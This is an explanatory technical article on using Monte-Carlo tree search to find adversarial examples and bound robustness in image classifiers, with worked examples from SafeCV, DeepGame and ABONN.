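# Monte-Carlo tree search for finding adversarial examples and verifying robustness in image classifiers

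## The robustness question and the basics of tree search

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list. A classifier that labels a photograph correctly may give a different label after a change that a person can hardly see. The robustness question is how small a change can alter the label, for a given picture and network. Monte-Carlo tree search (MCTS), a method first known for playing the board game Go, is one way to look for an answer. It builds up a change from many small moves and mostly explores the sequences of moves that have given the best results so far.

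### From pixels to a label

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes how a network usually classifies an image. The network receives the image as a list of numbers, with one value between 0 and 1 for each grey pixel and three for each colour pixel, so a colour image of 100 by 100 pixels is a list of 30,000 numbers. It computes one raw score, or logit, for every class. The softmax function then turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the label is the class with the largest number. With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the softmax gives roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the image gets the first label. This scheme does not prevent a small change in the pixels from producing a large change in the scores.

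An adversarial example is an image close to a correctly classified one that the network puts in a different class. The term comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), which showed that an imperceptible change, if chosen deliberately rather than at random, could alter a network's prediction arbitrarily. This was unexpected, because a tiny change cannot alter what a picture shows. Networks with a different number of layers or different training data also misclassified many of the altered images. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still uses this definition and illustrates it with two pictures of a panda that look identical to a person, only one of which the network labels "Panda". In *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018) show a traffic sign whose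 label changes from "go right or straight" to "go left or straight".

A search for adversarial examples can be targeted, meaning it aims for one particular wrong class, or untargeted, meaning it accepts any wrong class. The targeted task is at least as hard, because every targeted example also counts as an untargeted one.

### Four ways to measure a change

Researchers use several numerical measures of how close two images are. For example, in a grey image of four pixels with values 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, raising the first pixel by 0.3 and lowering the third by 0.4 gives 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. The table compares this change with one that moves all four pixels by 0.25 each.

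| Distance | What it measures | Two pixels move, by 0.3 and 0.4 | Four pixels move, by 0.25 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | number of changed values | 2 | 4 |
| L1 | sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| L2 | Euclidean length: square root of the sum of squares | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 | √(4 × 0.0625) = 0.5 |
| L-infinity | largest single change | 0.4 | 0.25 |

The two changes are equally large in L2 distance. The change to two pixels is smaller in L0 and L1, while the change to all four is smaller in L-infinity. A network can therefore look robust under one distance and fragile under another, so a robustness figure means little unless the distance is stated.

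Papers also compute L0 differently. Carlini and Wagner count a colour pixel once if any of its three values changes, while Wicker, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2017), in *Feature-Guided Black-Box Safety Testing of Deep Neural Networks*, count each value separately, so the same altered image can have an L0 distance up to three times as large. None of these distances matches human perception, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge. They use three of them, L0, L2 and L-infinity, because earlier work did.

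### The maximum safe radius

Wu and colleagues define the maximum safe radius of an image as the distance to its nearest adversarial example. The targeted radius counts only adversarial examples that the classifier assigns to a given target class, and the untargeted radius is the smallest of the targeted ones.

Their example is a picture of a cat outdoors, with distance measured in L0. Changing two well-chosen pixels alters the label and changing a single pixel never does, so the maximum safe radius is 2. If all the changes must fall within one part of the picture, altering the label takes three pixels in the sky or on the cat, four in the trees, or five in the grass. A search that tried only the grass would therefore return 5. This is a correct upper bound on the radius, because an adversarial example exists at that distance, but it is loose, at two and a half times the true value.

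A lower bound is a distance within which it has been proved that no adversarial example exists. For the cat, a proof that covers every one-pixel change gives a lower bound of 1, and since L0 distances are whole numbers, the radius must be at least 2. The two-pixel example shows that it is also at most 2, so the radius is exactly 2. On real networks the two bounds rarely meet. Carlini and Wagner observed in 2016 that lower bounds were much harder to prove than upper bounds, and that all attempts so far had relied on approximations. An upper bound is easy to get, but a weak search may give one that is too high to be useful.

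### Falsification and verification

A classifier is robust around an image if it gives the same label to every image within a chosen limit under a chosen distance measure, for instance within L-infinity distance 0.01. These nearby images form a region around the original. Falsification means disproving a claim of robustness by finding an adversarial example in the region. Verification means deciding whether the claim is true. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) defines the task in terms of scores, requiring the original class to score higher than every other class at every point of the region. A verifier returns "true" if this holds, and otherwise "false" with a counterexample.

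A single adversarial example disproves a claim of robustness, and anyone can check it by running the network once and measuring its distance from the original image. A search that finds none proves the claim only if it covered the whole region. Failed searches can mislead, as happened with defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect networks. Distillation had cut the success rate of the attacks then known from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner built three stronger attacks that found adversarial examples for 100% of the images they tried on distilled networks.

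Checking every image in a region is infeasible even for tiny pictures. A handwritten digit in the MNIST data set has 28 by 28 grey pixels, or 784 in total. If each pixel can keep its value or move one brightness step in a fixed direction, the region contains 2⁷⁸⁴ images, about 10²³⁶. If pixels can take any real value, it contains infinitely many. A proof therefore has to reason about whole sets of images at once.

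A sound verifier never declares an unsafe region safe, and a complete one always reaches an answer, given enough time. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) treats soundness and completeness as the most important way to classify verification methods in safety-critical settings. Some methods translate the entire network into logical constraints and pass them to a solver. These methods are sound and complete in theory, but the problem they solve is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *No Soundness in the Real World* adds that shortcuts inside the solvers can break soundness.

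Faster methods compute a range that is guaranteed to contain every output the network can produce in the region, but the range is usually too wide. Suppose the correct class's lead over its nearest rival is actually between 0.1 and 0.6 throughout the region, but the method can only establish a range from −0.2 to 0.9. The network is robust there, but the method raises a false alarm because its range includes negative values. A range from 0.05 to 0.7 would have proved robustness. Such methods are sound, because anything they prove is true, but not complete, because they fail to prove some true claims.

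An attack that only searches for adversarial examples can never confirm that a classifier is robust, because when it finds none, the correct conclusion is "unknown". Anyone who concludes "safe" instead is using the attack as an unsound verifier, since the search may have missed an adversarial example.

### How Monte-Carlo tree search works

MCTS dates from 2006, when Coulom combined random play with a growing search tree, and Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, supplied the selection rule that many later programs adopted. *A Survey of Monte Carlo Tree Search Methods* (Browne, Powley and colleagues, 2012) gives the standard form. The root of the tree is the starting position, each branch is a move, and each node is the position reached by the moves above it. Each node stores how often the search has passed through it and the total reward from those passes. The search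 repeats a round of four steps.

1. Selection starts at the root and goes down from node to node by a fixed rule, until it reaches a node with moves that the search has not yet tried.
2. Expansion adds one or more of these untried moves to the tree as new nodes.
3. A rollout, also known as a simulation or play-out, continues from a new node with random moves until the game ends. The end position yields a reward, for example 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.
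4. Back-propagation carries the reward up the path to the root. At each node on the way, the visit count rises by one and the total rises by the reward.

When the time is up, the program chooses the move at the root with the most visits or the best average reward.

Selection has to balance two aims. The search should return to moves that have done well, because more visits make their averages more accurate, but it should also try neglected moves, whose poor averages may be bad luck. Kocsis and Szepesvári took over a rule called UCB1, where UCB stands for upper confidence bound. *Generalized Proof-Number Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2025) still describes the resulting algorithm as one of the most common baselines. For each option the rule computes

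average reward + √(2 ln *n* / *m*)

where *n* is the number of visits to the current node, *m* is the number of visits to the option, and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The search takes the option with the highest sum. The square root acts as a bonus for neglect: it shrinks with each visit to the option and grows slowly while the search goes elsewhere. An option without any visits gets an infinite value, so every option has one try before any has a second.

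Suppose the search has visited a node ten times. It chose option A eight times, with an average reward of 0.6, and option B twice, with an average of 0.4. Suppose also that each further rollout through B returns 0.1.

| Visits to the node | Option A | Option B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.60 + 0.76 = 1.36 | 0.40 + 1.52 = 1.92 | B |
| 11 | 0.60 + 0.77 = 1.37 | 0.30 + 1.26 = 1.56 | B |
| 12 | 0.60 + 0.79 = 1.39 | 0.25 + 1.11 = 1.36 | A |

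The search tries B twice more despite its lower average, gets poor results both times, and switches to A. It will try B again later, since B's bonus keeps growing. Programmers often multiply the bonus by a constant to control how much the search explores. Winands, in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, gives 0.4 × √(ln *n* / *m*) as an example. With that smaller bonus, the scores in the first row of the table would be nearly tied, at 0.81 for A and 0.83 for B.

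### Trees too large to enumerate

Wicker and colleagues estimate that the tree of possible changes to an image has roughly 1000²⁰ (10⁶⁰) states for small images such as those in MNIST, and 50,000¹⁰⁰ (about 10⁴⁷⁰) for photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes.

MCTS can work on such trees because it doesn't list all their positions. It needs only the reward at the end of each rollout, so it doesn't require a way to score unfinished positions. It can stop at any moment and return the best result so far. The tree it builds is deep where rewards have been good and shallow elsewhere. Kocsis and Szepesvári explain that skipping half of the moves at every level of a tree 20 levels deep cuts the work by a factor of 2²⁰, about a million. In their experiments on artificial game trees, the number of rounds needed to settle on the correct move grew roughly as the square root of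 the number of end positions. The square root of 10⁶⁰ is still 10³⁰, so on images MCTS can only sample the tree.

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that, with this rule, the probability of choosing a wrong move at the root falls to zero as the number of rounds grows without limit. The theorem does not guarantee that any particular finite search has found the best move, and Winands notes that basic MCTS converges to the true value of a game but cannot prove it. Browne and colleagues also report an argument that MCTS with this rule does poorly in games such as chess, where many positions lead to a loss within a few moves. A single short line of play decides such a position, and averaging it with many harmless rollouts can hide it.

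SafeCV, by Wicker and colleagues, and DeepGame, by Wu and colleagues, use MCTS to search over changes to an image. Each move alters pixels, and a rollout ends when the class changes or the image passes the distance limit. Each adversarial example gives an upper bound on the maximum safe radius. DeepGame uses other algorithms to compute lower bounds, and these need a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the network's output can change as the image changes.

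*Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents ABONN, a program that searches over the parts of a proof instead. It uses MCTS inside branch and bound, a form of verification that splits a problem into sub-problems until it has proved each one safe or found an adversarial example in one of them. ABONN returns "false" at the first real adversarial example, "true" once it has verified every sub-problem, and no conclusion if time runs out. A region contains too many images to try them all, but the number of sub-problems is finite, as Zhang and colleagues point out, so a search over them that finds no adversarial example can end in a proof.

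## Turning an image into a tree of possible changes

A colour photograph of 4,000 by 2,000 pixels consists of 24 million numbers. Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Safety verification for deep neural networks with provable guarantees*, uses a photograph of this size to explain why a search needs some structure to decide where to start. SafeCV and DeepGame, which she helped to develop, structure the search as a game between two players, both of them routines in the same program. One player picks a part of the image and the other picks a change within that part, which splits one very large choice into two smaller ones.

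### The rules of the game

In each round, Player I selects a feature, a group of pixels such as an ear or a patch of sky. Player II then selects a pixel in that feature and raises or lowers its value by a fixed step size, tau. If the step would take the value below 0 or above 1, the value stops at that boundary. The next round starts from the altered image.

The game's state is the current image, plus the chosen feature when it is player II's turn. After each round, the program runs the network on the new image. Play ends if the network outputs the target label (or any wrong label, in an untargeted search), or if the image is further from the original than a distance limit, *d*.

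Suppose a grey image has four pixels with values 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4. The step size is 0.1, and the two features are the left pair of pixels and the right pair. In round one, player I picks the right pair and player II lowers the third pixel to 0.8. In round two, player I picks the left pair and player II raises the first pixel to 0.3. The L1 distance from the original is now 0.2. If the label has changed, these moves have produced an adversarial example at that distance.

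Each round of this small game offers eight possibilities (two features, two pixels in each, two directions), so there are 64 ways to play two rounds. They lead to only 33 different images, because raising the first pixel and then lowering the third gives the same image as making those changes in the opposite order, and some plays return to the original image. The rules allow player II to raise and lower one pixel forever, but random play eventually breaks out of such a loop.

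The current image determines what can happen next, whatever moves produced it. Wicker and colleagues could therefore prove that player I can do as well with one fixed choice for each image as with a strategy that uses chance or memory.

A move in DeepGame changes a single number, such as the red value of one pixel, while a move in SafeCV changes all of a pixel's colour values together. SafeCV's general definition also uses the step tau, but in their experiments Wicker and colleagues let each move set the pixel's values to 0 or 1.

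### Two ways to reward a play

SafeCV's reward is 1 divided by the distance between the final image and the original, so closer examples have higher rewards. An adversarial example at distance 0.4 has a reward of 2.5, and one at 0.8 has a reward of 1.25. DeepGame uses the distance itself as the reward, so finding the nearest adversarial example means minimizing the reward.

Plays that end beyond the distance limit earn rewards under the same formulas. If the limit is 1, a SafeCV play that fails at distance 1.05 earns 0.95, while a success at 0.9 earns 1.11. Any reward below 1/*d* therefore means the play failed, but a success near the limit earns only slightly more than a failure.

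With perfect play, the two rewards lead to the same image. But they can rank moves differently when results are averaged, and tree search scores a move by the average result of many random plays. For example, half the plays through move A might end in an adversarial example at distance 0.2 and half at distance 1.0, while every play through move B ends in one at 0.5.

| | Average distance | Average of 1/distance |
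|---|---|---|
| Move A (0.2 or 1.0) | 0.6 | 3 |
| Move B (always 0.5) | 0.5 | 2 |

Move A leads to the closest example, but B looks better by average distance. A looks better by average inverse distance because the inverse reward gives more credit to a move that occasionally does very well.

### Features from SIFT keypoints

SafeCV finds its features with the Scale Invariant Feature Transform (SIFT), an older computer-vision algorithm that doesn't use a neural network. SIFT blurs the image by increasing amounts and looks for spots, called keypoints, that are brighter or darker than all their neighbours in the same blurred copy and in the adjacent ones. For each keypoint, SafeCV uses the horizontal and vertical position, the size, and the response strength, which reflects how well the keypoint persists across the different amounts of blur.

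Keypoints alone do not cover the whole image, so Wicker and colleagues spread each one out into a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud of probability. For keypoint *i* at position (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*), with size *sᵢ* and response strength *rᵢ*, a pixel at (*pₓ*, *p_y*) gets the two factors

*aᵢ* = 1/√(2π*sᵢ*²) × exp(−(*pₓ* − *xᵢ*)² / 2*sᵢ*²)

*bᵢ* = 1/√(2π*sᵢ*²) × exp(−(*p_y* − *yᵢ*)² / 2*sᵢ*²)

and the keypoint gets the weight φ*ᵢ* = *rᵢ* / (*r*₁ + … + *r_k*), its share of the total response strength. A Gaussian mixture would normally add the clouds up, so that the probability of choosing the pixel is the sum of φ*ᵢaᵢbᵢ* over all keypoints. The paper instead prints a product over the keypoints, ∏φ*ᵢaᵢ* for the horizontal direction and ∏φ*ᵢbᵢ* for the vertical, and the conference version by Wicker and colleagues repeats it.

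The sum and the product give very different results. Suppose a single row of pixels has keypoints at columns 10 and 20, both of size 2, with response strengths 3 and 1, so their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. The sum is about 0.150 at column 10, 0.050 at column 20 and only 0.009 halfway between them, as a map of important places should be. The product peaks at column 15, where there is no keypoint, and is about 500 times smaller at the keypoints than at its peak.

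The product is probably a mistake, because SafeCV's random plays amount to sampling from the sum. Player I picks a keypoint with probability equal to its weight, and player II then draws a pixel from that keypoint's distribution.

SIFT needs only the image, so it is a black-box method. It is fast and deterministic, and it finds much the same keypoints after the image is scaled or rotated. Wicker and colleagues argue that when any visual system mistakes one object for another, the basic structure of the image must have played a part, and SIFT reliably locates that structure. For example, a few well-placed white pixels may look like an edge or hide a real one.

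They also warn against assuming that SIFT and a neural network pick out the same features, so SafeCV uses the keypoint weights as an initial guess and adjusts them based on the network's outputs. The adjusted weights depend on the target label. Single unrefined searches from one photograph reached "crane" after 572 pixel changes, "bell" after 1,895, "fountain" after 2,172 and "castle" after 2,553, and the most heavily weighted keypoints differed somewhat between searches.

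### Features from the network or from colour

DeepGame requires non-overlapping features that together cover the whole image. Wu and colleagues show three ways to obtain them. One uses SIFT, another measures how sensitive the network is to each pixel, and the last groups pixels by colour.

Wu's doctoral thesis, *Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2020), defines a pixel's sensitivity as the largest drop in the network's confidence that changing that pixel alone can cause. If the network labels a digit "4" with confidence 0.95, and the worst value for one pixel lowers this to 0.80, the pixel's sensitivity is 0.15. The program tries a limited number of values for each pixel, ranks the pixels by the largest drop it finds, and divides the ranking into groups, ten in Wu's examples. For a picture of a ship, the most sensitive groups together resembled the ship's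 outline.

These features show where this particular network is vulnerable, whereas SIFT provides only a guess. But finding them takes many queries to the network. Trying ten values for each of the 784 pixels of an MNIST digit produces 7,840 altered images, which a graphics processor can handle in large batches. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet networks, contains 150,528 values and would need about 1.5 million altered images.

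Measuring sensitivity one pixel at a time also misses pixels that matter only in combination. Testing every pair of pixels in an MNIST digit, with ten values per pixel, would take about 31 million images.

Wu and colleagues call this method "grey-box" because the features depend on the network. But the calculation in the thesis needs only the network's confidence values, not its weights or gradients, so it is still black-box in the sense that it uses only outputs. It would not work on a system that outputs only the final label.

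The colour method divides the image into superpixels, which are small patches of similar colour. DeepGame forms them with k-means clustering, which assigns each pixel to the nearest of *k* cluster averages. Like SIFT, the method is black-box because it doesn't use the network. The patches tend to follow visible regions such as sky or grass, so a result for one patch is easy to interpret, but a patch may have little effect on the network's output.

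As a last resort, any regular division of the input would work. Wicker and colleagues say their search can learn which parts matter even from random starting weights, though more slowly, and they suggest this approach for networks that classify something other than images.

### Helpful, hostile and random players

In SafeCV, player I always tries to reach the closest adversarial example, while player II can take one of three roles:

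- A cooperative player II picks the pixels that help most. The two players together then look for the nearest adversarial example.
- A hostile player II picks the pixels that help least within the feature that player I has chosen.
- A random player II, which Wicker and colleagues call "nature", draws pixels from the Gaussian clouds and picks the direction by chance.

The distance reached with a random player II lies between the shorter distance reached with a helpful one and the longer distance reached with a hostile one. The longer distance is a poor measure of the network's robustness, since a hostile player can keep choosing pixels that hardly affect the label until the play passes the distance limit. Wicker and colleagues used the cooperative version for their experiments, with random moves inside the rollouts.

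DeepGame assigns the roles differently. Its player II always tries to reduce the distance, player I either helps or resists, and there is no random player. If player I helps, the best play ends at the nearest adversarial example that steps of size tau can reach, and the distance to that example estimates the maximum safe radius. If player I resists, it picks the features in which an adversarial example is hardest to find, and the outcome is a different quantity that Wu and colleagues call feature robustness.

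### Feature robustness

Wu and colleagues explain feature robustness with the same picture of a cat outdoors that illustrates the maximum safe radius. Its features are the sky, the trees, the cat and the grass. The nearest adversarial example changes two pixels, which must lie in different features because an adversarial example within a single feature needs at least three changed pixels. A helpful player I can combine features and reach 2, the maximum safe radius. A hostile player I chooses only the grass and forces player II to make five changes, so the feature robustness is 5.

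| Pixels that may change | Where adversarial examples exist |
|---|---|
| 1 | nowhere |
| 2 | only across two features |
| 3 | also within the sky or the cat alone |
| 4 | also within the trees alone |
| 5 or more | within every feature, including the grass |

If an attacker can change four pixels, adversarial examples exist, but none changes only pixels in the grass. Wu and colleagues call this situation "controllable" because confining all changes to the grass would prevent a wrong label. If the attacker can change seven pixels, confining the changes to any one feature no longer prevents a wrong label. If the search is limited to four pixels, it can establish only that the feature robustness is greater than 4.

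Wu suggests that knowing an image's weakest feature is useful in practice, because every other feature withstands at least as much change. In the cat picture, the sky and the cat are the weakest features and withstand any two changes, so the trees and the grass do too. The image is still not safe against two changes, because the nearest adversarial example combines pixels from two features.

In the general definition, player I may choose a new feature in every round. Player II might start by changing the sky and then have to switch to the grass, where the earlier changes could be useless. But in the cat example and in DeepGame's experiments, the program finds a separate distance for each feature and takes the largest.

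Wu and colleagues tested this in 2018 on the picture of the ship, which they had divided into ten features by sensitivity. After one iteration of tree search, the most robust feature had an adversarial example at L2 distance 2.38. Further search found closer examples, which reduced this distance to 1.94 and then 1.75, and the most robust feature changed each time. All ten features are therefore fragile beyond a distance of 1.75. Changing a single value in any of the three most sensitive features was enough to produce an adversarial example.

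On a traffic sign showing a speed limit of 70, changing one pixel in any of the five most sensitive features was enough to change the classification. In at least one other feature, the tree search found no adversarial example within the distance limit. Wu and colleagues concluded that player I had won, meaning that a robust feature exists, but a failed tree search does not prove this.

### How large the tree is

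Each node in the game tree is a possible image, and each round leads one level down. If every pixel belongs to exactly one feature, choosing a feature and then a pixel within it is equivalent to choosing one pixel directly. With *n* pixels, there are *n* choices in each round and *n^h* ways to choose pixels over *h* rounds. Choosing one of two directions as well doubles the options in each round, so there are (2*n*)*^h* possible plays. For the four-pixel image and two rounds, this gives the 64 plays counted above.

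Wicker and colleagues estimate the size of the tree at 50,000¹⁰⁰ for ImageNet photographs and 1000²⁰ for small images. The bases are close to the number of pixels: a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph has 50,176, an MNIST digit has 784, and a small colour picture from CIFAR-10 has 1,024. This fits SafeCV, where a move changes a whole pixel. DeepGame changes one colour value at a time, so it has three times as many options on a colour image. If raising and lowering a value also count as separate moves, the tree for an ImageNet photograph grows from about 10⁴⁷⁰ to about 10⁵⁴⁸ plays.

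The tree is this large partly because it contains the same moves in different orders. Twenty changes to twenty different pixels can be made in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, all with the same result. Without these duplicates, there are still about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 pixels out of 1,000.

The exponents, 20 and 100, are rough guesses at the length of a play, which depends on the image and on how hard its label is to change. It also depends on the step size and the distance measure. Suppose that tau is 0.1 and every move changes a different value:

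- Under L1 distance each move adds 0.1, so a play reaches a limit of 2 after 20 moves.
- Under L2 distance, *k* moves give a distance of 0.1 × √*k*, so a play reaches a limit of 1 after 100 moves.
- Under L-infinity distance the first move gives 0.1 and further moves add nothing. With a limit of 0.1, a play could go on until it has changed every pixel, and every adversarial example along the way would earn the same reward.

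A smaller step makes the tree deeper. Halving tau to 0.05 doubles the L1 play to 40 moves and lengthens the L2 play to 400. For a small image, the number of L1 plays rises from 10⁶⁰ to 10¹²⁰.

### What a coarse step or a poor feature hides

A large step keeps the tree small but can jump over adversarial examples. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.40 and the label changes only when this pixel is between 0.52 and 0.57. With a step of 0.1, the pixel goes from 0.50 to 0.60, so the game contains no adversarial example for the search to find. With a step of 0.05, the pixel reaches 0.55, and the search can find an example at distance 0.15, although the nearest one is at 0.12.

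Wu and colleagues prove that the nearest adversarial example the steps can reach is never closer than the true nearest one. A distance found in the game is therefore a valid upper bound on the true minimum, though it may be loose.

SafeCV's jumps to 0 or 1 are the coarsest steps possible, and in the example above they would miss the adversarial values. The size of the jumps doesn't matter under L0 distance, which ignores how much each value changes, but they would give poor results under L1 or L2. Ordinary image files store 256 brightness levels, so a step of 1/255 would reach every image they can hold, but an L1 distance of 2 would then take 510 moves.

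Features cause a different problem, because they change how likely a random play is to reach a given image. In the cooperative game, they don't remove any image from the tree as long as they cover every pixel, since player I can switch between them. Suppose a program divides an MNIST digit into nine features of 20 pixels and a background of 604, and a random play picks a feature and then a pixel, each with equal chances. Each move has a 1 in 200 chance of picking a particular pixel in a small feature and a 1 in 6,040 chance of picking a particular background pixel. If the only nearby adversarial example requires changing two particular background pixels, two random moves hit both about once in 18 million attempts, compared with about once in 307,000 without features.

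SafeCV's Gaussian clouds have the same weakness. They give every pixel some chance of being selected, but for a keypoint of size 2, a pixel ten columns away is about 270,000 times less likely to be selected than the centre. Such pixels can matter, because Wu reports that some well-trained networks depended more on the background than on the main object. For those networks, a search that follows human perception would start with the less important pixels.

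In the competitive game, feature robustness depends on how the image is divided into features. If the whole cat picture is one feature, player I has nothing to choose, and the feature robustness equals the maximum safe radius of 2. If every pixel is its own feature, no feature contains an adversarial example, because changing one pixel never changes this label, and the feature robustness exceeds any limit. A feature robustness value is therefore meaningful only alongside the division used to compute it.

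## Running the search, step by step

SafeCV and DeepGame both follow the four standard steps of Monte-Carlo tree search. When they reach a leaf, they add every possible next move at once and run a rollout from each. They differ in how they choose a path down the tree, what they store at each node, and whether they ever commit to a move.

### SafeCV's two loops

Each node in SafeCV's tree stores the usual total reward and visit count. The algorithm that Wicker and colleagues give has one loop inside another:

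1. Set the root to the original image.
2. Go down the tree from the root, guided by UCB, until reaching a node without children.
3. Add all of that node's children to the tree.
4. From each new child, play random moves until the class changes or the image passes the distance limit.
5. Add each play's reward (1 divided by the final distance) to the total of the child and of every node above it, and raise their visit counts by 1.
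6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until an inner stopping condition holds, then make the root's child with the best average reward the new root.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 until an outer stopping condition holds, and return the root.

A Go program has to commit to a move so that its opponent can play. SafeCV has no opponent when its player II cooperates, so committing to a move only focuses the search, by making all later plays start from the altered image. If player II is hostile, SafeCV moves to the worst child, and if player II is random, it picks a child at random.

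The real program probably differs from the last step and returns the best adversarial example found in any rollout. The root is the image after the committed moves, and these may be too few to change its label. In their main comparison, Wicker and colleagues set the outer limit to 20 seconds and the inner limit to 60, so the program would commit to one move and stop. They may have swapped the two numbers, but even then it would commit to only three moves, while their MNIST examples needed about 14 changes on average. The documentation of a modified copy of *SafeCV* on GitHub supports this reading, since it lists the best adversarial example found as the output. It also lists a setting for how many pixels to remove in each "backtracking" step, which the published algorithm lacks. The copy's maintainer reports that the original code did not run without corrections.

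SafeCV's selection rule is sensitive to the units of distance because UCB1 assumes rewards spread across the range from 0 to 1. Under L0 distance, an adversarial example with 10 changed values gets a reward of 0.10 and one with 20 gets 0.05. The exploration bonus easily outweighs this difference, so the search divides its visits close to evenly. If two children average these rewards, the better one gets only about 640 of the first 1,000 visits. Under L2 distance, examples at 0.1 and 0.2 get rewards of 10 and 5, which makes the search almost entirely greedy. A child that scored 5 on its only visit would not get a second until its sibling had received more than 250,000.

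### DeepGame's single loop

DeepGame stores at each node the total distance reached by all plays through it, the number of those plays, and the closest adversarial example that any of them found. The root is always the original image. In the cooperative game, the distance to the example stored at the root is the current upper bound on the maximum safe radius, and it never rises as the search continues.

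To choose a path down the tree, Wu and colleagues give each child the weight

*d* · *n′*/*r′* + √(2 ln *n* / *n′*)

where *d* is the distance limit, *n* is the number of visits to the parent, *n′* is the number of visits to the child, and *r′* is the child's total distance. Since *r′*/*n′* is the child's average distance, the first term is the limit divided by that average. It has no units, which avoids SafeCV's scaling problem. Every new child gets a rollout immediately, so *n′* is never zero.

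For example, suppose the limit is 10 and the parent has two children:

| | Child A | Child B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 4 | 1 |
| Total distance | 20 | 8 |
| Limit divided by average distance | 10/5 = 2.00 | 10/8 = 1.25 |
| Exploration bonus | √(2 ln 5 / 4) ≈ 0.90 | √(2 ln 5 / 1) ≈ 1.79 |
| Weight | 2.90 | 3.04 |
| Probability of selection | 0.49 | 0.51 |

DeepGame draws a child at random with probability proportional to its weight, so here the two children are almost equally likely to be chosen. Standard UCB would instead take child B, which has the higher weight.

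This difference matters more as the search goes on. If the averages stay at 5 and 8, the bonuses shrink towards zero and the weights approach 2 and 1.25. Child B then keeps receiving about 38% of the visits, whereas under standard UCB its share would fall towards zero. With many children, the preference for good moves becomes very weak. If one child averages 5 and 199 others average 8, the best child receives about 0.8% of the visits in the long run, compared with 0.5% if the program chose uniformly at random.

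### One iteration on a four-pixel image

The four-pixel image from the previous section, with values 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.4, is small enough to follow a whole iteration of DeepGame. The step size is 0.1, the features are the left pair and the right pair of pixels, and the limit is an L1 distance of 1. Suppose that the toy network keeps its label as long as the third pixel is more than 0.45 brighter than the first. The difference is 0.7 at the start, so three steps are enough to change the label, and the closest adversarial example on the grid is at distance 0.3. (The true minimum is 0.25.)

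In the first iteration the root has no children, so the program adds both features and plays one rollout from each. The rollout from the left pair raises the first pixel and then the fourth, then lowers the third, the second and the third again. The difference between the third and first pixels is now 0.4, and the label changes at distance 0.5. The rollout from the right pair exceeds the limit and ends at distance 1.1 with the label unchanged.

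The second iteration goes as follows.

- Selection: the left pair has weight 1/0.5 + √(2 ln 2) ≈ 3.18 and the right pair 1/1.1 + √(2 ln 2) ≈ 2.09. The probabilities are 0.60 and 0.40. Suppose that the draw picks the right pair.
- Expansion: player II can raise or lower the third or the fourth pixel, so the program adds four children.
- Rollouts: after raising the third pixel, the play fails at distance 1.1. After lowering it, the play happens to raise the first pixel and lower the third again, which changes the label at distance 0.3. The play that starts by raising the fourth pixel succeeds at 0.7, and the one that starts by lowering it fails at 1.1.
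- Back-propagation: the four distances add up to 3.2. The program adds this sum to the totals of the right pair and the root, adds 4 to their visit counts, and stores the new closest example at both.

| Node | Visits, before → after | Total distance, before → after | Closest example, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 2 → 6 | 1.6 → 4.8 | 0.5 → 0.3 |
| Left pair | 1 → 1 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.5 → 0.5 |
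| Right pair | 1 → 5 | 1.1 → 4.3 | none → 0.3 |

The upper bound is now 0.3, the best that this grid allows. But the next selection has a 0.66 probability of choosing the left pair, because the right pair's average distance is 0.86. DeepGame reports the closest example it has found but chooses branches by their average distance, so the search does not necessarily return to a branch where it found a very close example.

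With the same six plays, SafeCV would compute average rewards of 2.0 for the left pair and 1.5 for the right pair, and would commit to the left pair. It could still reach the closest example, which also raises the first pixel, because the order of the moves doesn't matter.

The four rollouts in this iteration took at least 32 runs of the network, one for each round. Real images can require far more. If an MNIST digit has a background feature of 604 pixels, expanding that feature adds 1,208 children, one for each pixel and direction. With a step of 0.1 and an L1 limit of 2, a failed rollout lasts at least 21 rounds, so one iteration could take 25,000 runs of the network.

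### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule is a time limit, but the result then depends on the computer. A graphics processor that runs the network twice as fast completes twice as many plays and may find a closer adversarial example for the same image.

Wicker and colleagues also use a rule they call 1/ε-convergence. The program stops after 1/ε consecutive iterations, rounded up, without improving on the best example so far. They ran experiments with ε at 0.1 and 0.05, so the limits were 10 and 20 iterations. ε does not bound the error, so stopping at ε = 0.05 does not mean that the distance found is within 5% of the minimum.

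Stopping after ten or 20 iterations without improvement can be too soon. If each iteration has a 5% chance of finding a closer example, the chance that ten in a row find nothing is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and for 20 in a row it is still 36%. The program would have to wait for 59 iterations to bring this chance below 5%. The real chance of improvement is unknown and usually falls as the best example gets closer, so a waiting time that suits the start of a run may be too short later.

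### What the convergence claim means

Wicker and colleagues state that the search is guaranteed to converge once it has expanded the whole game tree. Every image on the grid is reachable by some sequence of moves, so a search that has tried all sequences has found the closest adversarial example on the grid. Wu and colleagues make the same claim for DeepGame.

One of SafeCV's theorems claims more than its proof supports. It states that no adversarial example on the grid is closer to the original image than the one the algorithm returns, and the paper defines the returned example as the output under whatever stopping conditions the user has set. The theorem is false for a search that stops early, because the proof shows only that some play leads to the closest example, and the search may not have tried that play.

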